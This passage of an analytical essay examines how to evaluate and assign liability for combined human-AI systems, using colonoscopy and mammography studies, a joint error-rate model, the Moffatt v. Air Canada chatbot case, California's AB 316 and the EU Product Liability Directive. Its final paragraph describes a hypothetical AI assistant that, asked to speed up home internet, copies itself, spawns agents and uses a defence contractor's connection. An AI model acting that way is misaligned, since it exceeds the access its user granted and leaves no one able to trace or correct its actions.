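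Attention can also fade because nothing happens, whether or not the person trusts the machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian after driving itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the operator at the wheel. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary of the official investigation, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified the pedestrian for most of that time, and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the operator had been looking down for almost six seconds. A more attentive operator might have braked, but the design relied on the operator to keep paying close attention while having nothing to do.

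Frequent alarms create a different problem. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, 880 of them with software that alerts the doctor to suspected polyps. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. With the software, the rate was 49.9% in the day's first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate was 39.4% early and 40.9% late, so the software's benefit had disappeared by the later procedures. The researchers suspect that people respond less to alerts after seeing many of them. They infer this from the detection rates, and patients later in the day might differ. Ordinary tiredness is a less likely explanation, because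 it should have lowered the unaided rate too.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Budzyń and colleagues studied whether AI also affects how doctors work when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced a polyp-detection program in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

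With the program switched on, the same doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 25.3%. An auditor who compared AI days with AI-free days in early 2022 would have credited the program with almost three extra percentage points. But the doctors' rate with the program was slightly lower than their rate without it in 2021, although that difference was not statistically significant. If exposure to the program caused the fall in their rate without it, the program had lowered the baseline the auditor used to judge it.

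Other causes are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity at the four centres, and they performed almost twice as many of the studied colonoscopies as before. This may have changed the mix of patients and the pace of work. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). Romańczyk was surprised by the overall result and suspects over-reliance, according to Fortune (2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

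In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

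| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Compared with the first phase, only the inexperienced doctors' rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. Some of them did few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting change in that group.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. On this view, the Polish decline may have been temporary. Using AI may have weakened the doctors' habit of looking carefully rather than their ability to recognise a polyp, and that habit could return once they know that no software will help them.

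Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched cases. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that unaided detection did not decline, and that it improved among doctors who were already good at it. The research team included developers of the software. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a less reassuring result from the same study: invasive cancer was found at more than twice the rate in the group without AI, possibly because the software distracted doctors in the other group with trivial growths.

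These studies give an agency reason to doubt that a caseworker's accuracy before she started using the model shows how well she would perform without it now. They do not establish that people generally lose skill when they work with AI.

### Unforeseen repairs and unrepeatable software

People also fix problems that no designer thought of. A caseworker who notices two identical May slips can phone the claimant, even if the office has no procedure for duplicates. Bainbridge's irony implies this, since the operator is there to do what the designer could not automate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes taking over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence among the ways human oversight can reduce harm. These are reasons to expect repairs, but they don't show how often people manage them. Repairs can also hide faults in the software. If one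 caseworker phones everybody with a duplicate slip but doesn't report the fault, it won't show in the office's results until she retires.

AI components are increasingly unlike conventional software. Gaube and colleagues point to their probabilistic and opaque workings, to agents that act on their own over several steps, and to drift, a change in a model's effectiveness over time. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same file may produce a different summary on a second run. An agent that consulted a live website may find a different page there the next day, and the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the mistake. An exact replay can then be as impossible for the software as for the caseworker. Software's remaining advantage is that it can be tested repeatedly, provided someone has kept a copy of the model. An investigator can run that copy on the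 same file a thousand times and count the refusals, whereas a caseworker would probably remember the file by the second attempt.

Software is also less stable than the comparison suggests. An unchanged model may get worse at its job because parliament amends the benefit rules or employers change the layout of wage slips. The agency can at least insist on a fixed version of the model, but it can't hold the caseworker's behaviour constant in the same way, and she may adapt to the model without anybody deciding that she should. This difference would largely disappear if the software also adapted to its users.

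People are much harder to interchange than AI models. In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' individual rates ranged from 13.0% to 35.0%, though they all used the same AI system. Differences between their patients may account for some of that spread. Still, Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison of detection programs from several makers that found only minor differences. Replacing one AI model with another can change an office's decisions, but an office can also use an exact copy of a model, which it can't do with a caseworker.

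The caseworker's testimony is a different kind of evidence from the explanation a language model can produce on request. Investigators can sometimes check the model's explanation by changing the input and running the model again, but they can't check the caseworker's account this way. She can, however, tell them things that nobody thought to log, such as a manager's remark that morning about slow colleagues.

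The difference between people and models in rights and blame remains almost entirely. An agency can copy, test or delete a model without its consent. But the Norwegian doctors gave informed consent to the use of their records, and a caseworker, who can deserve blame, can also reasonably expect to hear the case against her and answer it before anyone disciplines her.

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) object to separating people and machines so sharply. They argue that the two produce action jointly, so nobody can assign responsibility to separate actors, and that people can also act automatically. In their example, a boy's hand-washing during the pandemic becomes a compulsion, and researchers offer his family a place in a study of a wristband that alerts its wearer to rising stress. His therapists would depend on sensor data whose processing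 they barely understand. These points are a good reason to examine the manager's quota and the provider's software before blaming the caseworker. They do not make the model a candidate for blame, and Kropp and Renner's own definition of responsibility allows only a person or an organisation to be the responsible party.

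## Testing the combined system and testing its parts

An agency can test the benefits office's model alone, the caseworkers without the model, or the decisions the two produce together. These tests can give quite different results. Caseworkers and a model that each do well alone may still produce poor decisions together, because the caseworkers may change the wrong recommendations. An office may also get good results even though either the model or the caseworkers contribute almost nothing.

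### The joint error rate

Suppose that each recommendation and each decision is simply right or wrong. Three quantities then determine how often the office gets a claim wrong:

- $e$, the AI's error rate, is the share of files on which the model makes the wrong recommendation;
- $c$, the catch rate, is the share of those errors that the caseworker corrects;
- $f$ is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns.

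A decision can go wrong in two ways. The model may err and the caseworker may let the error through, which happens in a share $e(1-c)$ of all files. Or the model may be right and the caseworker may overturn it, which happens in a share $(1-e)f$. No file can go wrong in both ways, so the joint error rate is the sum:

$$\text{joint error rate}=e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

The agency can measure $e$ by testing the model alone. It can't get $c$ or $f$ from separate tests of the model and the caseworkers, because both quantities describe what a caseworker does when she sees a recommendation. A caseworker who works out 97 incomes in 100 correctly by herself may still catch almost none of the model's errors if she stops working out incomes once the model does it for her. So the agency can't calculate how well the office will do from separate tests of its parts.

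The formula also implies that the caseworker's review improves accuracy only if she corrects more files than she spoils, that is, if $ec$ is larger than $(1-e)f$. Suppose she catches 60% of the model's errors and overturns 1% of its correct recommendations. If the model errs on 10% of files, her review lowers the error rate to 4.9%. If the provider then improves the model until it errs on only 1% of files, and her rates stay the same, her review raises the error rate to about 1.4%.

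### Two offices with the same score

Here are two invented offices with the same joint error rate.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate ($e$) | 10% | 5% |
| Catch rate ($c$) | 60% | 2% |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned ($f$) | 1% | 0% |
| Joint error rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Joint error rate after a faulty update adds ten points to $e$ | 8.8% | 14.7% |

In 1,000 files at Office A, the model makes 100 mistakes. The caseworkers correct 60 of them, miss 40, and wrongly change 9 of the 900 correct recommendations, which leaves 49 wrong decisions. At Office B the model makes only 50 mistakes and the caseworkers correct one, which also leaves 49. An auditor who sees only the finished decisions may be unable to tell the offices apart, however many files she reads. She could miss that Office A's caseworkers mostly make up for a weak model, while Office B has a good model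 and a human review that hardly functions.

The difference between the offices becomes visible when the provider ships a faulty update. Each extra percentage point of AI error adds $1-c-f$ points to the joint error rate, which is 0.39 points at Office A and 0.98 at Office B. Caseworkers at A keep most of the added errors from reaching claimants, while nearly all of them get through at B.

This calculation assumes that the caseworkers behave as before, which they may not. A run of absurd recommendations might make Office B's caseworkers more careful. Office A's caseworkers might catch the old errors but miss the new ones. If they catch none of the new errors, Office A's joint error rate rises to 14.8%, slightly worse than Office B's. So even a catch rate carefully measured last year may not predict how well caseworkers will catch a kind of error they have never seen.

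### What experiments found about combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly in units of standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

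An agency that compares its caseworkers' performance with and without the model will therefore often see an improvement, and may overlook that the model would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation. The comparison can then be the right one, because the agency only needs to know whether the model helps.

The average also hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

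| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the formula, $e$ is 27% in both rows, so if the AI was as accurate with people as without them, the difference must come from $c$ and $f$. With the hotel reviews, people changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones, for a net loss of 4 correct answers in 100. With the birds, they had a net gain of 17 in 100, so they caught at least 63% of the AI's errors. A test of the AI alone would have given the same score for both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, though the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

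These experiments predate most of the AI systems in use today. Researchers mostly ran them on their own platforms, some with students or crowdworkers, and the results varied enormously from one experiment to the next. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more combinations may do worse than the AI alone, but experiments from before mid-2023 can't establish that. They do give good reason not to assume that adding a person to an AI system, or an AI system to a person, yields the best of both.

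A more recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds that the strongest evidence of benefit in medicine is in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

### A trial of a whole workflow

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images. The trial therefore tested the combination of the software, the radiologists and the rule that decided how many of them read each examination.

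Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to the AI group or to standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. This is a good outcome for testing the whole system because it counts cancers the system missed, regardless of which part missed them.

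There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new workflow as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of the interval is just below that. So the trial shows that AI-supported screening isn't much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

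The AI group did have significantly higher sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. That is 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups were random and almost equal in size, they should have contained about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers found may therefore be tumours that would have surfaced only after the two years, or never. Finding a tumour early is useful if it would have surfaced later, but finding one that would never have surfaced leads to unnecessary treatment.

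Even with that reservation, a health service has most of what it needs to decide whether to adopt the workflow. According to Lund University, the workflow cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and was not much worse, possibly better, on the main outcome. The service doesn't need to know whether the benefit came from the risk scores, the marks on the images or radiologists looking harder at high-scoring examinations, and this can't be determined from the main results.

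They also apply to only one arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a fixed threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Screening in that study also improved on conventional reading. But because only MASAI's radiologists could rely on the AI during their own reading, neither study's result is much evidence of how the other arrangement would fail.

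The software has also changed since the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 has been available since December 2024. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. Of the 200 interval cancers, 90 had the highest score with the old version and 89 with the new. Comparing only these totals would miss that 23 of the cancers gained the highest score and 24 lost it.

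The new version is a better component on most of these measures, but the study did not test whether it makes a better workflow, because no radiologist in the study worked with either version. The new version also gave the highest score to 31.4% of the examinations that had led to false alarms, compared with 25.2% for the old version. A radiologist who sees that score might be more likely to call the woman back, or might learn to discount it.

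Moving the workflow to another country raises similar doubts. Kalyan Sivasailam, who founded an Indian radiology AI company, told Telegraph India that image quality in India varies dramatically between a large city centre and a rural district hospital, and that the software would need validation on the equipment used there. England is running its own £10 million trial, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

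### What regulators of medical devices ask for

Regulators have moved towards testing people and software together. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common approaches, published ten principles for medical AI in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The seventh asks developers to assess "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation", and to consider users' skills, how well they understand the software's limits, and whether they may rely on it too much. The eighth calls for tests under clinically relevant conditions that take relevant subgroups into account. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* restates the seventh principle and was drawn up by the British regulator, the MHRA, with its American and Canadian counterparts. IMDRF's draft *Technical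 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) builds on the principles to cover the whole life of a product.

The American regulator, the FDA, went into more detail in draft guidance of January 2025. It separates performance validation, which measures how well the device meets its specifications, from human factors validation, which examines whether the intended users can use it safely. The FDA warns that good results in some subgroups may hide worse results in others when a manufacturer evaluates only the total population. It also asks manufacturers to report any difference between the version they tested and the version they released, and to assess how that difference could affect safety. The two versions of Transpara illustrate this problem. The guidance is not yet binding, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security firm, still described it as a draft in October 2026.

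The FDA proposes to ask for a description of each model, detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one, in addition to closed assessment. But both kinds of evidence come from the manufacturer, which can test its software with a sample of doctors but doesn't decide how many scans a hospital will later give each doctor to read in a day. The human-AI team that treats patients may therefore differ from the one that passed the test, even if the software is identical.

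### When every component passes its own check

Error rates are averages, and an average can look fine while one group of people bears most of the errors. Checking each component separately may not bring this to light. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give an example from lending. Their setting contains AI components but no people, and two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has "thin files", meaning few credit records, so the components are less certain about its members. Each component computes a cautious score:

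$$\text{score}=\mu-\lambda s+\epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, $s$ is the uncertainty for the applicant's group, $\lambda$ is how heavily the component penalizes uncertainty, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The component approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold.

Suppose two applicants have the same estimate of 0.60, with no noise, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.50. The applicant with a full credit record has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51, so she gets the loan. The applicant with a thin file has an uncertainty of 0.65 and scores 0.60 − 0.195 = 0.405, so he doesn't. (The uncertainties and $\lambda$ match the starting values in the paper's simulation; the estimate and the threshold are invented.) The check on each component covers only whether it treats two applicants with the same cautious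 score in the same way. Every component always does, so they all pass on every decision.

In the simulation, 200 such components respond to a shared signal about losses by becoming increasingly averse to uncertainty. As $\lambda$ grows, so does the penalty for a thin file. The difference between the two groups' approval rates rises from 0.05, the simulated lender's limit, to 0.41, yet no component ever fails its check. When a monitor tracks this difference directly and constrains components that exceed the limit, the difference stays at 0.052. This result is idealised because the monitor always has the true difference and acting on it has no downside.

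The example is less about combination than its title suggests. Each component on its own already disadvantages thin-file applicants, and someone who compared its approval rates for the two groups would notice. The check misses the problem because it starts from the cautious score, which already reflects the disadvantage. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call it mainly an example of a shared signal and uneven measurement, and they claim nothing about real lending. It does show that passing every check is no evidence about an outcome that none of the checks measured.

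*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) provides better evidence that combining matters. It compares language models working alone with groups of them discussing the same financial cases. The groups usually showed slightly less gender bias than their members, but in extreme cases they showed up to ten times as much. The members' own results did not predict which would happen. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) reports experiments that feed bias into networks of models. Some models ignored it, some adopted it, some pushed against it, and others changed their answers in no consistent direction.

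These experiments also involve no people. A caseworker could reduce such a bias or add to it, because she may catch errors more easily for one group of claimants than for another. Suppose that 900 of Office A's 1,000 claimants have ordinary jobs and 100 are seasonal workers. If the office gets 3% of the ordinary claims and 22% of the seasonal ones wrong, it makes 27 + 22 = 49 errors. This is the same 4.9% overall error rate as before, and it doesn't show how much worse the office does on seasonal workers' claims.

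### What a closed test can license

A good closed test can justify letting an office continue while its model, rules, claims and workload stay much as they were during the test. Within those limits, a regulator needs only the office's joint error rate, which already includes the effects that the caseworkers and the model have on each other. The sample also has to be large enough. With 49 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen files, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6%.

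The overall figure doesn't support any conclusion about seasonal workers, but a regulator can study them without opening the system by sorting the results by type of claimant. MASAI's researchers did much the same for age and breast density. They found that the gain in sensitivity held across both, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to where they began. The usual obstacle is a small sample. If 22 of 100 seasonal claims are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%, so the regulator would have to deliberately draw a larger sample of these claims.

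The combined system is harder to assess under new conditions. After the law or the model changes, the agency can run another closed test, as England is doing with a new population, but if it tests on live claims, errors will affect some claimants before the results are in. To predict the effect of a change beforehand, the agency needs to know something about how the system works internally, especially how many and what kinds of the model's errors the caseworkers catch.

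A closed test, however large, cannot show what the model and the caseworkers each contributed. To find out, someone has to record the model's recommendation alongside the final decision, work out the right answer, and count how often each side was wrong. This is a fairly modest way to open the system, but it can take many files because a good model gives the caseworkers few real errors to catch. Auditors therefore sometimes plant known errors. Without this comparison, Office B can truthfully report that it decides more than 95% of claims correctly, but it has no grounds for telling claimants that its caseworkers protect them from the model's mistakes.

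## Holding the organisation answerable without looking inside

A claimant who falls behind on her rent after a wrongful refusal needs someone who has to pay her, and she doesn't need to know how many of the model's errors the caseworkers catch. Courts faced this problem long before AI, whenever several people in an organisation could have caused a loss. They make employers pay for the wrongs of their employees, and they require organisations to take reasonable care over the systems they run.

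### Liability for employees and for systems

Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The relationship can be temporary. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California explained that nurses normally become the temporary servants of the surgeon in charge during an operation. If a nurse leaves a sponge inside the patient, the surgeon may be liable, and it is no defence that he had delegated the job of preventing such mistakes.

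Vicarious liability covers only what employees do as part of their work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite a California case in which a hospital was not liable for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault fell outside the scope of employment. For composite systems there is a bigger difficulty, which is that some employee normally has to have done wrong. A caseworker who had twelve minutes for the file may have been as careful as anyone could be, and the model is not an employee and can't be negligent. The office can then make a wrongful decision without any individual wrong for the agency to answer for. (The claimant would probably start with an appeal against the refusal anyway, which could get her the arrears but perhaps not the late fees on her rent.)

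An organisation's liability for its own systems fills part of this gap. The claimant argues that the agency itself was careless, for example because it bought a model with no check for duplicate slips or set too high a quota. Moving the work elsewhere may not free the agency from liability. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the interface boundary, where a task begins and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review and sign-off lie. An agency could let another company's AI agent read the wage slips and still have to defend the refusal itself. Hydari and Muzaffar expect the two boundaries to separate in this way where outputs are hard to verify or responsibility is hard to transfer. They illustrate the theory with examples and do not test it, but it fits what happened to Air Canada.

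### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how little a tribunal may need to know about an AI system. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

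Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't refund the difference.

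Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

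The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proven, but his reasons cite no evidence about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline had not told him what kind of chatbot it was. In effect he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to account for it, so the assessment was closed even though the claim was formally about fault.

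The airline's silence hurt it in other ways too. It relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of the real bereavement fare, and Rivers therefore assumed that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little.)

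The decision is not a strong precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to a lawyers' mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, so nobody tested the arguments very hard. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) described it as an incremental step, since the law had already dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. A better-prepared airline might have produced records of thorough testing to show that it had taken reasonable care, and Moffatt might then have lost even if the chatbot had given the same wrong answer.

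### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

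The law is mainly preventive. In their analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), California Senate Judiciary Committee staff found no case in which the defence had succeeded. They gave one example of an attempt, Moffatt, and quoted a BBC report that attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, although they were Rivers's.

The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read California's *AB 316* (2025) as excluding all evidence about the AI. The Legislature's amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained. The final text allows a defendant to contest causation and foreseeability, and to present evidence that someone else was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

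In California, then, the benefits agency could not defend itself by arguing that the model decided on its own to count May twice. It could still argue that the claimant's double upload contributed to the refusal, or that the provider was to blame. It might also argue that nobody could have foreseen how the model would treat two identical slips, but that comes close to the defence the law bars. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) notes that developers and deployers may be unable to foresee what autonomous systems do, and this would make such an argument attractive. Courts will have to decide when a defendant's claim that its AI was unpredictable amounts to blaming the AI.

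Srinivasan points out a different limit in a blog post on AI agents from several companies working together. One company's agent may choose other companies' agents while it is running, so no human selected the combination that caused the harm. She objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. As worded, the law seems to deny it to every company that developed, modified or used the AI in question. But the plaintiff still has to find out who those companies are and what each contributed. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents. She also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility.

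### Making the defendants explain

A court can go beyond removing a defence and infer fault unless the defendant explains what happened. The traditional doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), requires an accident of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, a cause within the defendant's exclusive control, and no contribution from the plaintiff.

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in October 1939. He testified that before he lost consciousness, the anaesthetist laid him against two hard objects near the top of his shoulders. He woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later became paralysed and wasted away. He sued the doctors and nurses who had treated him and the owner of the hospital. They replied that he could not show which of them had injured him or with what, and that some of them were not responsible for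 the others.

The trial court threw out the claim, but the Supreme Court of California reversed. It held that everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body or the instruments had "the burden of initial explanation", even though no single defendant had controlled everything. Its main reason was that the defendants, unlike Ybarra, had access to the evidence. Without the doctrine, he could recover only if the staff chose to reveal who had injured him. The court limited its decision to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during treatment, and later applied it to a surgical team that had left a foreign object in a patient's abdomen.

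At the second trial, every defendant who had attended Ybarra testified that they had seen nothing that could have injured him. Their experts thought an infection was to blame. Ybarra's experts and a court-appointed expert thought he had suffered a physical injury, and the judge agreed. He found all the defendants liable, though he allowed that their explanations might be honest. The California Court of Appeal upheld this in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), quoting Justice Holmes's remark that "law does not always keep step with logic". Ybarra won without anyone establishing what had happened to his shoulder, and some of those who had to pay had probably done nothing wrong. That may be tolerable for compensating a patient, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining a nurse.

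The doctrine would fit the benefits claimant's case badly, even though she, like the unconscious patient, sees nothing of what happens. An office that decides thousands of claims will probably get some wrong however careful everyone is, and the claimant contributed to the error by uploading the slip twice. A court might more readily infer negligence from a more glaring failure, such as an office refusing everyone whose surname began with the same letter.

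The argument from access to evidence applies beyond the doctrine. *Mohamed v. Air Canada* (2023), cited in a later Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, required the airline to prove whether a flight delay was within its control, because the airline was best placed to explain its own delays.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union takes a similar approach to products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and counts software as a product. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier.

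Suppose screening software gives a woman's mammogram a low risk score, the radiologist misses a tumour, and the cancer spreads before anyone finds it. She sues the software's manufacturer. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the software did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use.

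Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what she can't prove is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In practice it can keep its software closed, but it then risks losing the case. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden of proof.

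The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's mistake, so the patient doesn't have to divide the harm between the software and the doctor. But she must show, with or without the help of a presumption, that the software was defective, and a composite system can fail without a defective product. If the software was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect, and the radiologist missed the tumour because the hospital had given the radiologist too many scans to read, the patient would need a claim against the hospital under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in such rules but withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

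The directive would do little to help the benefits claimant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It covers lost income support only if the loss results from one of these harms.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December". Because the old directive covers products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

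Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known public progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The national versions will differ somewhat. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a defendant presents existing evidence, and excludes fines as a means of enforcement. The difference could matter a great deal to someone whose case depends on thousands of lines of software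 logs.

Britain may follow. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, with a final report expected in late 2027.

### Corporations run by AIs

Most of these rules are useful only if the victim can find someone to sue, and Arbel and colleagues worry about cases in which she can't. They imagine a user in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the door, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them made the decision to use it.

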